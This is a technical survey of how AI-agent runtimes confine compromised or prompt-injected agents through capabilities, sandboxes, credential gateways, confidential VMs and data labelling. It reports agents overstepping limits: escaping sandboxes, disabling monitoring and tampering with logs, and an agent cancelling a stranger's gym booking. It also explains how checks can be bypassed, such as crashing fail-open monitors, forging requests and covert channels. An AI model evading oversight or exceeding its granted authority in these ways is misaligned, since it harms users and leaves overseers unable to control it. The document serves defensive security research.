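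Like a contract checker, the attenuated function `upload_report` belongs to the trusted computing base. In the graph, the agent links to `upload_report`, which links to `network`, so an analysis of links alone has to assume that the agent might eventually obtain the whole network. Only someone who reads the function can see that it never passes `network` to the agent. The function is shorter than a general checker, but a system with many tools needs many such functions.

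### Three designs for agents

TACIT is the design closest to the theory. Martin Odersky, who designed the Scala programming language, and four colleagues describe it in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*. The agent writes short Scala programs instead of issuing tool calls, and a compiler checks each program before it runs. The researchers assume that the cloud model writing these programs may cooperate fully with an attacker.

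In an ordinary object-capability language, nobody can tell from outside which references a function has kept. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, records them in the function's type, so a library can require a function that holds none. TACIT wraps secret text in a container that accepts only such functions. The agent's code can summarise the text or count its words, but the result stays in the container, and the code that produced it cannot send anything. Types also limit how long a program can keep a reference. TACIT grants access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any program that tries to keep that access longer. TACIT also bans unchecked type conversions and reflection, which lets a program inspect and manipulate its own structure, so that programs cannot discard the records in their types.

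Odersky and colleagues gave two models a software project with a folder of secrets. They combined 12 tasks with 10 attacks by planted text, and added 11 prompts in which the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. With the container in place, no secret appeared in the output in any of each model's 131 trials. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The comparison rests on these 13 leaks, most of which came from hostile users, not planted text. But the compiler's guarantee does not depend on the sample, so the trials mainly test whether the implementation has an obvious flaw. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, TACIT blocked all but one attack.

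Agents performed about as well writing typed programs as they did making ordinary tool calls. In simulated customer service, three models' success rates were 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls, perhaps because the compiler's error messages helped them. On a set of real software bugs, the one model tested solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) concentrates on revocation. A coding agent often needs a file for one step and then keeps access to it for the rest of the task. In the paper's example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one file and later has to change a second. The paper's monitor, PORTICO, starts the agent with the first file, its test and the test command. When the agent asks for the second file, PORTICO checks that the task's contract allows the request and issues a handle tied to that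 file, kind of access and phase of the work. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the agent's options and rejects any further use of it. Reopening the grant takes a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval, so the agent can't regain access by arguing for it.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same handles at the same moments but never revoked them. PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse a handle after its grant had closed, while the other version permitted all ten. This difference follows almost directly from their designs. The more informative result is that both versions completed the same tasks, so revocation did not interfere with the work. In a separate comparison over four episodes, he showed the model a wider range of possible requests while enforcing the same rules. No forbidden action went through, but refusals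 rose from 67 to 84, which suggests that agents plan around the requests they can see.

In the running example, if a PORTICO grant stays open until the tests pass, an attacker who wrote the tests can keep it open by making them fail. To prevent this, the contract's author would need to add a time limit or close the grant on an event that the attacker cannot delay.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) deals with agents that change while they run by loading new skills, writing their own tools and starting child agents. The runtime keeps the tools visible to a model separate from the actions its process may take, so adding a tool does not expand what the process may do. A child agent receives the same capabilities as its parent or narrower ones, and restoring an agent from a saved state does not restore capabilities that have since been revoked.

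Zhang's capabilities are records in the runtime that each name a holder, a resource, a set of rights and, optionally, an expiry date and a number of uses. They are therefore closer to the list that Dennis and Van Horn's supervisor kept than to references in a programming language. A capability alone does not permit an operation, which must also fall within any limit set for the task, satisfy a fixed policy or a human approver, and fit the remaining budget. In 33 test tasks, the runtime let through no unauthorised effects and wrongly refused no legitimate ones (0 of 119 for each). Zhang also ran 42 sessions with real models, but the paired comparison among them varied which tools the model could see, not whether the runtime checked authority, so it does not measure how much harm the checks prevented.

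### References and signed tokens

Some agent systems use "capability" to mean a signed token. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes one such system. A policy engine examines each proposed tool call and, if it approves, issues a token that lists the agent, action, resource, declared purpose, session, expiry time and number of permitted calls. The agent presents the token with its call. A gateway verifies the signature, compares the token with the request, and forwards the call to the tool.

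An agent can pass a weaker token to another agent in the same session. If the parent token covers action a on resource r, with b permitted calls, expiry time e and d further delegations, the child token must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

This is attenuation in arithmetical form. Because d falls at every step, no chain of delegations can continue forever.

A token is data, so any channel that carries text can carry it. In the running example, the approved report could take a token to the attacker. In Miller and Shapiro's model, only knowledge limits access to data, so anyone who can work out a number has it, even if the number is someone else's private key. An object reference cannot pass through a channel that carries only data. Miller and Shapiro build a one-way link between two programs that passes integers but blocks references, which lets them control exactly what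 authority the programs can share. If authority took the form of integers, it would pass through the link too.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reduce this risk by tying each token to one agent and one session and making it expire quickly, after 30 seconds in their banking example. A copied token is then useless to anyone else, but the gateway has to check who is presenting the token and whether it matches the request. An object reference requires no identity check, and calling it is itself the request, so there is nothing to match. Tokens do have the practical advantage of working between machines that share neither memory nor an operating system.

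AgentCap's results are good, within the usual limits of such benchmarks. It lowered the attack success rate for GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 on both AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another collection of prompt injections. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on either benchmark, though the researchers ran each condition only once. Part of this protection comes from a rule that checks where an argument originated. For example, it refuses a payment if the recipient's name appeared only in untrusted text.

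### When the attacker leaves the language

The rules for obtaining references constrain code only if the code cannot bypass them. In Miller and Shapiro's model, the component that starts new code must ensure this, either by verifying the code or by using hardware protection. These two methods differ greatly when the agent is compromised.

If the language enforces the rules, the attacker has to escape the language, for example by exploiting a flaw in the compiler or runtime, calling a library written in another language, or launching another program. An outside program has whatever access the operating system gives it, and the types in the agent's code don't restrict it. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that once the agent starts an external process, their guarantee is only as strong as a list of permitted commands, and they recommend adding a sandbox.

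In the running example, the attacker does not need a flaw. An agent that holds only `upload_report` has no test results to report, so it also needs a reference that runs the tests. A build tool runs the code in a project's build files and tests, so permitting one for a project the attacker can write to lets the attacker's code run. TACIT's description nevertheless gives `sbt`, Scala's build tool, as an example of a safe command to permit.

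The outcome is different if the capability is a handle that a broker or the kernel looks up in its own list. Hostile machine code can send the broker any number, but the broker acts only on numbers that match an entry it has made for that agent. File descriptors, the numbers by which Unix programs refer to open files, already work this way. The attacker can use every handle the agent holds, in any order and for any purpose, but can't create a new one. This protection holds only if the handles are the sole route to the outside. If the process can also open files by name, the attacker will bypass the broker that way, as in Commey's tests without a sandbox.

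| Design | Where the capability resides | If hostile native code runs on the agent's side | What the threat model covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT | In types that the compiler checks | Lost, unless a sandbox confines the process | Hostile Scala code, but external programs only as far as the list of commands |
| Agent libOS | In records that the runtime keeps | Lost if the code runs under the host's account | Hostile tool code that goes through the runtime, but no direct bypass |
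| PORTICO | In handles that the monitor looks up | Holds if the monitor is out of reach and a sandbox closes other routes | A misled model, but no compromise of the runtime |
| AgentCap | In signed tokens that a gateway checks | Holds on the same two conditions, except for the rule on where arguments came from | A misled model, but no bypass of the tool interface |

Three of the four papers thus exclude the case that matters most for a fully compromised agent, and the fourth leaves it to a sandbox. The designs are still useful. Santos-Grueiro treats the sandbox as a fixed layer underneath PORTICO, and the combination would be stronger than either alone. But none of the reported results covers an attacker's machine code running beside the agent. Agent libOS comes closest to covering this case. It provides a single entry point to the runtime for tools that the agent writes, but Zhang does not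 claim that this securely confines arbitrary code. Some external tool servers also run as native programs under the host's account, and the design trusts them.

AgentCap's exception in the table comes from the wrapper between the agent and its tools. The wrapper records which text came from which source, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that it does so correctly. An attacker who controlled the wrapper could label a recipient's name as part of the user's instructions. Signatures would not help, because the policy engine would be signing a decision based on false records.

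### Is handing over a tool the same as authorising its use?

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) argues that choosing which tools an agent has does not authorize every call it makes with them, and that popular software treats the choice as if it did. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. Each lets a developer choose an agent's tools, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are acceptable before the call runs. An agent with a refund tool can therefore refund any amount to any correctly formatted destination.

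He demonstrated the problem with a simulated merchant. A fixed model output contained a call to redirect the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain's ordinary dispatch code executed it. His own checker, ScopeGate, refused the identical call because the account was not on a list that the operator had written beforehand. ScopeGate also refused all 48 of his prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read ScopeGate's reasons for refusing, and it permitted all ten legitimate calls. Checks on values are easy to get subtly wrong, and an early version had allowed a payment whose amount was a special "not a number" value, which the comparison with the spending limit failed to catch. His attacker "controls content, not code", so these tests also don't cover native code.

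A capability designer can accept the audit's findings and still reject the conclusion. The audited frameworks let the model pick a tool by name and fill in an account number as text. Mellafe Zuvic calls the failure a confused deputy and cites Hardy, whose compiler accepted the name of a debugging file in the same way. The agent received a tool that can pay anyone, so in the object-capability sense it never had a capability for a particular account. The designer would instead give it a function that pays this merchant's registered account and takes no account number, just as `upload_report` takes no address. Duffy points out that programmers can make capabilities as fine or as coarse as they wish, because they can build new ones from those they have.

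This reply is convincing when the operator knows the right values in advance, but a support agent has to refund whichever customer has a valid complaint. The designer could stop the agent from inventing a recipient by providing a lookup function that returns a reference to one order, refundable up to the price paid. A hijacked agent could still refund the wrong order among those it can look up. The limit on the amount is also still a check on a value, so the remaining disagreement is over whether the programmer should write that check inside the function or at a gateway.

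*ToolFence* (2026) combines the two approaches. A grant covers a class of future calls and states where their sensitive arguments must come from, for example the user or a named tool. The monitor still compares each call with the grant, the current stage of the work and the remaining budget. A language model judges requests for new grants during the run, so this part of the design is open to the objection against letting a model decide. The model does not see the concrete values in the proposed call, which removes one way of influencing it.

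### Contracts attached to capabilities

*Declarative Policies for Capability Control* (Dimoulas, Moore and colleagues, 2014) combines capabilities with declared contracts. It starts from the weakness already seen in `upload_report`, that a powerful reference is safe only while all the code holding it behaves correctly. Its example is a web page with two plug-ins, a to-do list and a deadline manager, each of which gets a restricted view of the browser's storage. To be certain that neither plug-in ever gets full access, a programmer has to trust the code that creates the views and any other code that both holds the storage reference and interacts with the plug-ins.

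Their solution attaches a policy to the capability itself. The simpler kind of policy lists the components that may use the capability. A *higher-order contract*, a run-time check that stays with a value as it moves between components, blocks use by any component not on the list and identifies the component at fault. A stricter kind lists the components that may influence how others use the capability. In the example, the deadline manager also displays third-party advertisements, and the advertiser should not be able to affect the storage, even through the deadline manager. Run-time contracts cannot enforce this, so the researchers use a type system that tracks information flow. They prove that both methods work for programs in a small formal language, including programs that mix components with and without policies.

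For the upload job, an operator could attach one line to the network reference stating that only `upload_report` may use it. If the set-up code then passed `network` to the agent by mistake, the agent's first attempt to use it would fail. The operator could review that line without reading the set-up code, which is the main advantage of a declared contract. The agent would still start with a single narrow reference. Dimoulas and colleagues assume that every component runs in a capability-safe language. The test programs in the example do not run in one, so a boundary outside the language has to limit their access to files and the network.

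## The case for enforcement outside the agent's machine

Even with a careful contract or a single narrow capability, an operator can lose control if an attacker takes over the program that enforces it. On this view, where a check runs matters more than how the policy is worded. Allowing a machine to connect to only one address is a crude rule, but it protects more than a subtle rule that the attacker can switch off, as long as it is enforced somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

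The same reasoning applies to each layer of a computer. A check in the kernel still works after an attacker takes over the harness, but a single flaw in that kernel can give the attacker control of the check too. A check on the host, outside a virtual machine, still works after an attacker takes over the virtual machine's kernel, but not after the attacker escapes to the host. Neither AgentBound nor CompGuard has checks outside the kernel that the agent's own programs use.

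Agents have already broken through such layers. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report from October 2026 that describes several agents escaping different sandboxes during training. According to *Airlock*, later audits found that some agents had hidden their actions by disabling monitoring and tampering with logs. The paper also cites *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that agents can escape containers by exploiting misconfigurations and software flaws.

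### Where a check can intercept an action

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) lists exactly three places where software can intercept an agent's action: a hook inside the harness that runs around each tool call, a program on the tool protocol between the harness and the tool servers, and a proxy on the web connection to the model's provider. All three watch messages between the model, the harness and its tools. Test code that opens a file directly sends no such message, so for a compromised agent the list should also include the kernel, the network exit and the boundary of a virtual machine.

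| Where the check runs | What it sees | What it cannot see | What the attacker must break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The parsed tool call, the agent that made it and the harness's own state | What a program does once the call has started it | The harness's process |
| Tool protocol | Calls to tool servers and their results, as structured messages | Anything code does without a tool server | The intercepting program, or nothing if code has another way out |
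| Proxy to the model's provider | Text going to and from the model | Which of several agents is acting, and anything code does without the model | The same |
| Proxy at the only network exit | The destination and, in protocols it can parse, the operation and content | Files read and programs run inside the sandbox | The proxy, or the barrier that closes other exits |
| Kernel | Requests for files, connections and new processes, from any program | The task that a request serves | The kernel |
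| Host, outside a virtual machine | Files and network traffic that cross the boundary | Processes and memory inside | The hypervisor, which runs the virtual machine, or the host software that serves it |
| Separate hardware-isolated virtual machine | The same crossings | The same | The hardware, its firmware or the software in the checking machine |

Bhardwaj and colleagues treat the harness, a proxy to the provider, and the tool protocol as complementary places for enforcement. A hook in the harness has the richest information but needs an adapter for every agent framework. A proxy works with any framework but has to reconstruct the meaning of a call from raw traffic. The tool protocol is structured and independent of the framework, which makes it an attractive compromise when the threat is a misled model.

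Placement also determines whether a check can stop an action in time. Software that sees a tool's request can stop the tool from running. Software that sees only the result can withhold it from the agent, but by then the tool may already have deleted a file. The open-source library that Bhardwaj and colleagues describe comes with a list of the places where it cannot prevent an action, because a product advertised as "enforcement" may only be able to act after the tool has run. They also distinguish checks that block an action when the checker itself fails from checks that let it through. An attacker can bypass the second kind by crashing it.

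Claude Code's sandbox shows what the kernel can enforce alone. It lets commands read files, limits writes to the workspace and denies network access by default. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about steps the sandbox made safe. In the running example, the planted test code could read the secret file under these rules but would have no network connection to send it through. Once the operator opens a connection for the report, protecting the secret depends on whatever controls that connection.

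### One exit, with the real keys outside

Several products block every route out of the sandbox except one, where they apply a policy check. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* describes an open-source tool from AWS, in preview for Macs with Apple chips. The operating system confines the agent, and four checkpoints handle its actions: two interpreters run its shell commands and Python code, a broker passes on its calls to MCP servers, and a gateway controls its network traffic. Each checkpoint uses the same policy engine, which refuses anything that no rule permits. Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's account of the design, says the sandbox exists to guarantee that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box".

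The checkpoints write to a shared history, so a rule can depend on something the agent did earlier with a different tool. For example, a rule can block web requests once the agent has read from a folder of customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script. This rule is the two-state automaton from the discussion of contracts. Other rules can allow the agent to publish code only after the tests pass, or cap a payments service at $100 a day. In AWS's demonstration, an agent may post to Slack up to three times in ten minutes. A fourth attempt returns an error that identifies the rule, so the agent can wait before trying again. The same error also reveals the limit to a hijacked agent.

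If the operator grants a file directly in the configuration, the operating system controls access to it, and the policy engine's history doesn't include the agent's reads of it. Suppose the operator of the test-and-upload job grants the whole project folder this way. When the test code reads the secret file, the automaton stays in Clean, so the upload still goes out. To prevent this, the operator has to leave the secret file out of the direct grants, so that the agent can reach it only through the interpreters.

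The network gateway also lets an agent use a key that it never holds. The procedure has four steps:

1. The operator stores the real key outside the sandbox and gives the agent a placeholder.
2. The agent's program puts the placeholder in a request, exactly where the real key would go.
3. The gateway checks the request against the policy.
4. If the policy permits the request, the gateway replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on.

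Nono, a sandbox from the company nolabs, gives each tool call a placeholder instead of the real key, along with access to the files it needs and a few permitted addresses. All of these expire when the call ends. In Help Net Security's *Nono*, co-founder Luke Hinds says that a trusted proxy outside the sandbox takes the real key from secure storage, such as the operating system's keychain, and adds it only to requests for the approved service. *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA*, from Cloudflare, announces a similar feature for agents that run on Cloudflare's servers.

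Substitution lets a job use a secret and still upload its report afterwards, which the automaton could not do. If the secret never enters the sandbox, the report cannot contain it. An attacker who hides the placeholder in the report gets a string that works only through this gateway.

This protection works only if the gateway can decrypt the traffic and parse its format to find the placeholder. The published descriptions mostly concern web services, and the database password in the example would need a gateway that can handle the database's login procedure. Abdollahi and colleagues point out that a service may also repeat a key in its reply, which would bring the real key into the sandbox. Substitution doesn't protect secrets that are not credentials, such as customer records or unpublished code. It also doesn't stop an attacker from using a key. While the sandbox runs, hostile code can send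 any request that the policy permits, and the gateway will insert the real key.

### How much of the agent to put inside

NVIDIA's OpenShell shows how a product can change where it enforces a policy while keeping the policy much the same. In May 2026, *How OpenShell Works* described a supervisor inside every sandbox. The supervisor started the agent as a restricted child process, applied the file rules and routed the agent's network traffic through a policy proxy. The sandbox boundary would not have separated the supervisor from an attacker who escaped those restrictions and gained administrator rights in the sandbox.

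Abdollahi and colleagues describe the later design, in which the supervisor runs separately, for example in its own container. Users interact with a gateway, which creates agents and passes on their policies and credentials. A small unprivileged process in the sandbox intercepts the agent's network calls and forwards them to the supervisor. OpenShell calls this process a broker, although it makes no decisions about network requests. The supervisor checks each call and opens the real connection itself. A final component starts these parts and blocks every network route out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor, so hostile code that bypasses the broker still has only that route.

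According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the supervisor can also distinguish between operations at the same address, such as by permitting a read but refusing a write, if the operator has configured it for that kind of traffic. It inserts real credentials only after the request passes both a network check and a check on the use of the credential.

Anthropic's products have moved in both directions. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs inside it. A persuasive planted instruction, or a tired user's approval, can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox. Keeping the process outside does not help much if input from inside the sandbox can influence its decisions.

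The first version of Claude Cowork removed this weakness by running the entire agent in a virtual machine. No process outside it had the authority to grant an exception. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine received only a limited session token that could be revoked separately. The user chose which folders to share and could make them read-only or forbid deletion.

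When Anthropic ran the harness inside a virtual machine, the whole product stopped working if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the harness to the host and left only code execution inside. It also moved local tool servers to the host, partly because some of them had to reach databases and other programs there. Anthropic thinks moving the harness reduced security only minimally, because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, uses the same arrangement, with the harness in what its documentation calls trusted infrastructure.

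This arrangement is better against hostile test code, since the tests can no longer reach the harness. It is worse if the attacker gets into the harness another way, such as through a settings file, as happened with Claude Code, because the attacker's code then runs on the host. A hijacked model can also call a tool server that runs on the host, and Anthropic leaves it to administrators to decide which of these servers to allow. Anyone who assumes that the attacker controls the harness, as Commey does, should want all of the agent inside.

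### Airlock: two machines that the host cannot read

These designs rely on a trustworthy host. If an agent escapes to the host, or the host's own software is hostile, the supervisor is compromised along with everything else on it. Airlock, a prototype by researchers at Imperial College London and Microsoft, is meant to remove the host from the trusted computing base. It uses confidential virtual machines, in which the hardware protects memory and processor state from the host's operating system and hypervisor.

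Running the agent and its supervisor together in one such machine would protect both from the host but leave the supervisor exposed to the agent. Airlock therefore uses two machines. One contains the agent, its tools and OpenShell's forwarding process. The other, which Abdollahi and colleagues call the Airlock machine, contains the supervisor, policies, credentials and log.

The agent's machine can reach the network and disk only through a simulated socket device and a simulated file system. The Airlock machine serves both through memory that only the two machines can access. Trusted firmware sets up this memory, removes the memory that the agent's machine would normally share with the host, and blocks later changes. Remote attestation, in which the hardware certifies what a machine started with, lets an outsider check that the two machines are paired.

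When the agent makes a network request, the forwarding process intercepts the call and passes it to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request against the policy. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens the connection through its own network interface and relays the data. An attacker who controls the kernel of the agent's machine can replace the forwarding process and forge requests, but the supervisor treats every request as untrusted and checks forged ones the same way.

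The Airlock machine handles file requests similarly. It resolves each path without following links out of the shared directory, then compares the path with a list of rules. The guarantee seems weaker than for the network, because the rules depend on which user is asking, and the agent's kernel supplies that information. An attacker who controls this kernel could presumably label a request as coming from an administrator process on the machine. Such processes have their own rules and aren't covered by the narrower ones the user wrote for the agent. In the running example, the operator would be safer leaving the secret file out of the shared directory than relying on a rule that blocks access to it.

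Airlock also protects evidence. The Airlock machine records policies, file decisions and network connections, links the records by hashes, and copies them every few seconds to an outside ledger that accepts additions but no changes. A new encrypted web connection can't be undone, so it has to wait until the ledger has its record, but file accesses don't wait. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock machine, the earlier history survives, except for the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups.

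### What Airlock guarantees and what it costs

The threat model is close to the strict meaning of a compromised agent. The attacker may run any code in the agent's machine, control its kernel and collude with the host. Abdollahi and colleagues trust the hardware, the firmware and everything in the Airlock machine, and they trust the user to choose a sensible policy. On those assumptions they claim that:

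- file and network requests remain subject to the policy;
- the agent cannot read the credentials kept in the Airlock machine, which uses them only for approved requests;
- the host cannot read or alter what passes between the two machines;
- the agent cannot alter the log or prevent the Airlock machine from keeping it.

As a fallback, the design keeps the user's credentials from the agent, so the agent still has none of them if it finds a network route around the Airlock machine.

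The guarantees do not cover physical attacks, denial of service, the correctness of the agent's output, or misuse of a service that the policy allows. Data on disk needs separate protection, or the host could restore an old copy. Some of Lampson's covert channels also remain. The agent's machine must involve the host to use certain simulated device registers, so an agent colluding with the host could encode data in the values or timing of those accesses.

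No commercial processor with the necessary Arm features was available, so the researchers checked Airlock's functions in an emulator and measured its speed on a development board that imitates the protected environment in software. The baseline in the table's first row is a signal relayed by the host, and the baseline in every other row is a single machine that holds both the agent and its supervisor.

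| Measurement | Baseline | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two machines, median | 38.5 µs | 9.9 µs |
| 64-byte message and echo, median | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
| 256 KB message and echo, median | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |
| Socket throughput | – | 51–70% lower |
| Throughput of small writes forced to disk | – | 35% lower |
| Local processing per agent task, mean | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |
| Whole agent task, mean | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |

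Signals are faster because the firmware delivers them without involving the host. Bulk transfers are much slower, but agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. Model calls took more than 70% of the total time over 12 benchmark tasks, each run six times. A task therefore took only 7% longer with Airlock, although local processing took 33% longer. Turning on the outside ledger raised the mean task time from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, mostly because the average task opened 14.6 connections and each connection waited about a quarter of a second for its record.

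These figures suggest that the design's overhead is acceptable, and real hardware may be faster. They are not evidence that the design withstands attack. Abdollahi and colleagues argue for its security by analysis and report no attempts to break it. The board they used for the measurements also lacks the hardware checks the analysis depends on.

### Less meaning, more code

Moving a check away from the agent makes each action harder to interpret. At a gateway, a request for an approved address looks the same whether the user's task or a planted instruction led to it. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their security software, which normally monitors every process on an employee's computer, showed a single virtual machine but not the processes inside it. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

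Anthropic faced the same problem when it had to stop misuse of its own approved address. To its servers, a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's request, and its origin is visible only inside the virtual machine. Anthropic therefore added another proxy inside the virtual machine that passes only requests carrying the session's own token. The proxy can check a request's origin there, but an attacker who gains administrator rights in the virtual machine may be able to interfere with it.

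Defenders of outside enforcement can reply that much of this lost information was never reliable. A harness can report the user's task, the agent's reason for a call and the name of the program making it, but once the harness is compromised, the attacker controls those reports. An outside check should therefore rest on facts it can establish without the agent, such as the destination, the amount of data, the number of earlier requests and the sandbox they came from. This reply is convincing for a fully compromised agent. But when only the model has been misled, which is the more common case in tests, ignoring the harness's reports throws away information that is still true.

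A designer can recover some of an action's meaning by adding parsers to the outside check, for instance for shell commands, Python and the formats of particular web services. These parsers enlarge the trusted computing base, and the attacker chooses their input. Brooker concedes that Strands Box has more code to trust than plain isolation does, including complex interpreters and protocol interceptors, and that a bug in this code could let an agent bypass the policy. AWS wrote the code in Rust, which rules out many memory errors, and tested it with malformed input.

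Airlock has the same difficulty despite its hardware. The prototype adds about 8,800 lines of code to the Airlock machine and 629 to the firmware, and the machine also runs a Linux kernel and OpenShell's supervisor. An attacker who finds a flaw in any part that handles the agent's requests could take over the machine that holds every credential. Anthropic's experience supports this worry, because the hypervisors, system-call filters and container software in its products have held up, while the proxy it wrote itself to check destinations failed.

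An operator can reduce this risk by placing a plain firewall outside the policy engine and allowing traffic only to the approved address. The firewall doesn't have to interpret shell commands or track earlier requests. If an attacker breaks the policy engine, the operator loses the engine's finer rules and any keys it holds, but the firewall still limits where the data can go. The test-and-upload job has a single destination, so the firewall takes one line of configuration. This is harder for an agent that has to browse the web, because no short list covers the addresses it needs.

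## When the harmful action is one the contract permits

A firewall that allows traffic to one address doesn't control what the agent sends there. Supporters of the fourth position on the runtime layer accept that access rules can determine which operations an agent may use, but say the rules can't determine whether a particular call serves the user. They therefore argue that the layer must also track where the data in a call came from and what the user asked for.

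### The cancelled reservation

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported a case in which nobody had attacked the agent. A man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him into a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list for a second class and, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, asked whether he could move up. The agent cancelled the reservation of the stranger who was first on the list, and couldn't undo this when Andrew told it to. The gym's booking system did not check whether a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking.

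The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) argues that no isolation boundary would have stopped the agent. Andrew had given it access to the booking service, which it needed to do the job. The cancellation used an operation offered by an approved service, so a virtual machine around the agent, a gateway holding the real credentials and a firewall with one permitted address would all have let it through. According to CoSAI, the agent's authority specified which endpoint it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI wants every action tied to the person the agent is acting for, an operation, a particular resource and a condition.

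The gym's server was the right place to enforce this, but a runtime layer on the user's side could also have refused the call if it had recorded either of two facts. First, the identifier of the stranger's booking presumably came from the gym's waiting list, not from Andrew or a list of his own bookings. Second, Andrew had asked a question and had not ordered a cancellation.

### Labels that follow the data

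Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, updates the labels as programs combine the data, and checks them before anything leaves. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes the simplest version, in which data is either public or secret and anything derived from both is secret. A more detailed label holds two sets: the readers R who may receive a value, and the sources S that influenced it. If a program computes c from a and b, then

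R(c) = R(a) ∩ R(b) and S(c) = S(a) ∪ S(b).

Combining data can therefore only shrink the set of permitted readers and lengthen the list of sources. In the running example, suppose an attacker plants an instruction for the agent to hide the database password in the test report.

1. **Label the inputs.** The layer gives the secret file one permitted reader, the developer. The other project files have two, the developer and the report service.
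2. **Propagate.** The agent combines the password with the test results. The only reader the two have in common is the developer, so the report now has only that reader.
3. **Check at the exit.** Before the upload, the layer looks for the report service among the report's readers, doesn't find it, and refuses.
4. **Release, if justified.** Some results depend on a secret but are harmless, such as the number of failed tests. A trusted rule can add the service back to their readers, which is called declassification.

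Encoding the password does not help the attacker, because the report's label depends on the data used to compute the report, not on how the report looks. Unlike the two-state automaton, labels still allow an upload after the program has read the secret, if the agent did not use the secret to make the report.

Code can also leak a secret without copying it. A test might pass if the password's first character is a letter and fail otherwise. To catch this, the layer has to label the result based on the condition the code tested as well as the values it wrote. Language models are harder to track than code because anything in a model's context may influence anything it writes, so the output has to carry the combined label of the whole context. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that this label can quickly become too restrictive for the agent to do its work.

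### CaMeL keeps untrusted data away from the planner

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and trusted descriptions of the tools. It writes a Python program that contains every tool call the job may need, and an interpreter runs the program. When a step requires reading untrusted text, for instance to summarise a document, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. The summary goes into a variable whose contents the planning model never sees. Planted text can affect which of the program's branches runs, but it can't add a tool call.

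Planted text can still corrupt the arguments of a planned call, so CaMeL also labels every value. It calls these labels capabilities, but they are tags on data, not the unforgeable references of the object-capability designs. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), they record each value's sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policies, which are small Python functions that check the arguments and their labels and allow or deny the call.

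CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to original figures quoted in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026). In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo with three newer models, which completed only 35% to 60% of the tasks, compared with 63% to 76% without a defence. The most successful group of attacks still worked up to 36% of the time, which is surprising for a design that fixes the plan in advance. Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, so their configuration may explain part of this result.

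CaMeL's protection also does not extend across agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents: one to query a database of job applicants, one to send messages and one to coordinate the other two. They planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator followed their plans exactly, but the coordinator put the retrieved text into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's words and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. A version called multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents in separate channels. On the researchers' multi-agent benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

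The bigger difficulty for a coding agent is that "run the tests" is a single call in the plan, so the interpreter receives the output but no record of which files the test program combined to produce it.

### Checking each action against its sources and the request

Two designs from 2026 allow the model to read untrusted text and put the check immediately before a tool acts. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, describes one of them, CXI, which is meant to prevent "authority laundering". For example, an agent may use a build log to find out which file failed. But text in the log should not be able to choose a database tool, mark a change as approved or trigger a second write. CXI checks three things before a call:

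- **The fields.** Each sensitive argument must come from a trusted source or from a *typed release*, a value that trusted code has validated for one particular field. A file path from the log may fill the path field of a write request, but not its approval field.
- **The effect.** If the tool will interpret the payload, trusted code must have approved the exact result. For a patch, this means the change it makes to the repository, not the patch's text.
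- **The invocation.** The action needs permission to happen now. CXI uses up this permission when it admits the call, so planted text can't cause a repeat.

All three approvals refer to the same fingerprint of the action, so any later edit to the action invalidates them. In the reservation case, a CXI policy could have refused the cancellation either because the booking's identifier came from an outside source or because nobody had authorised a cancellation.

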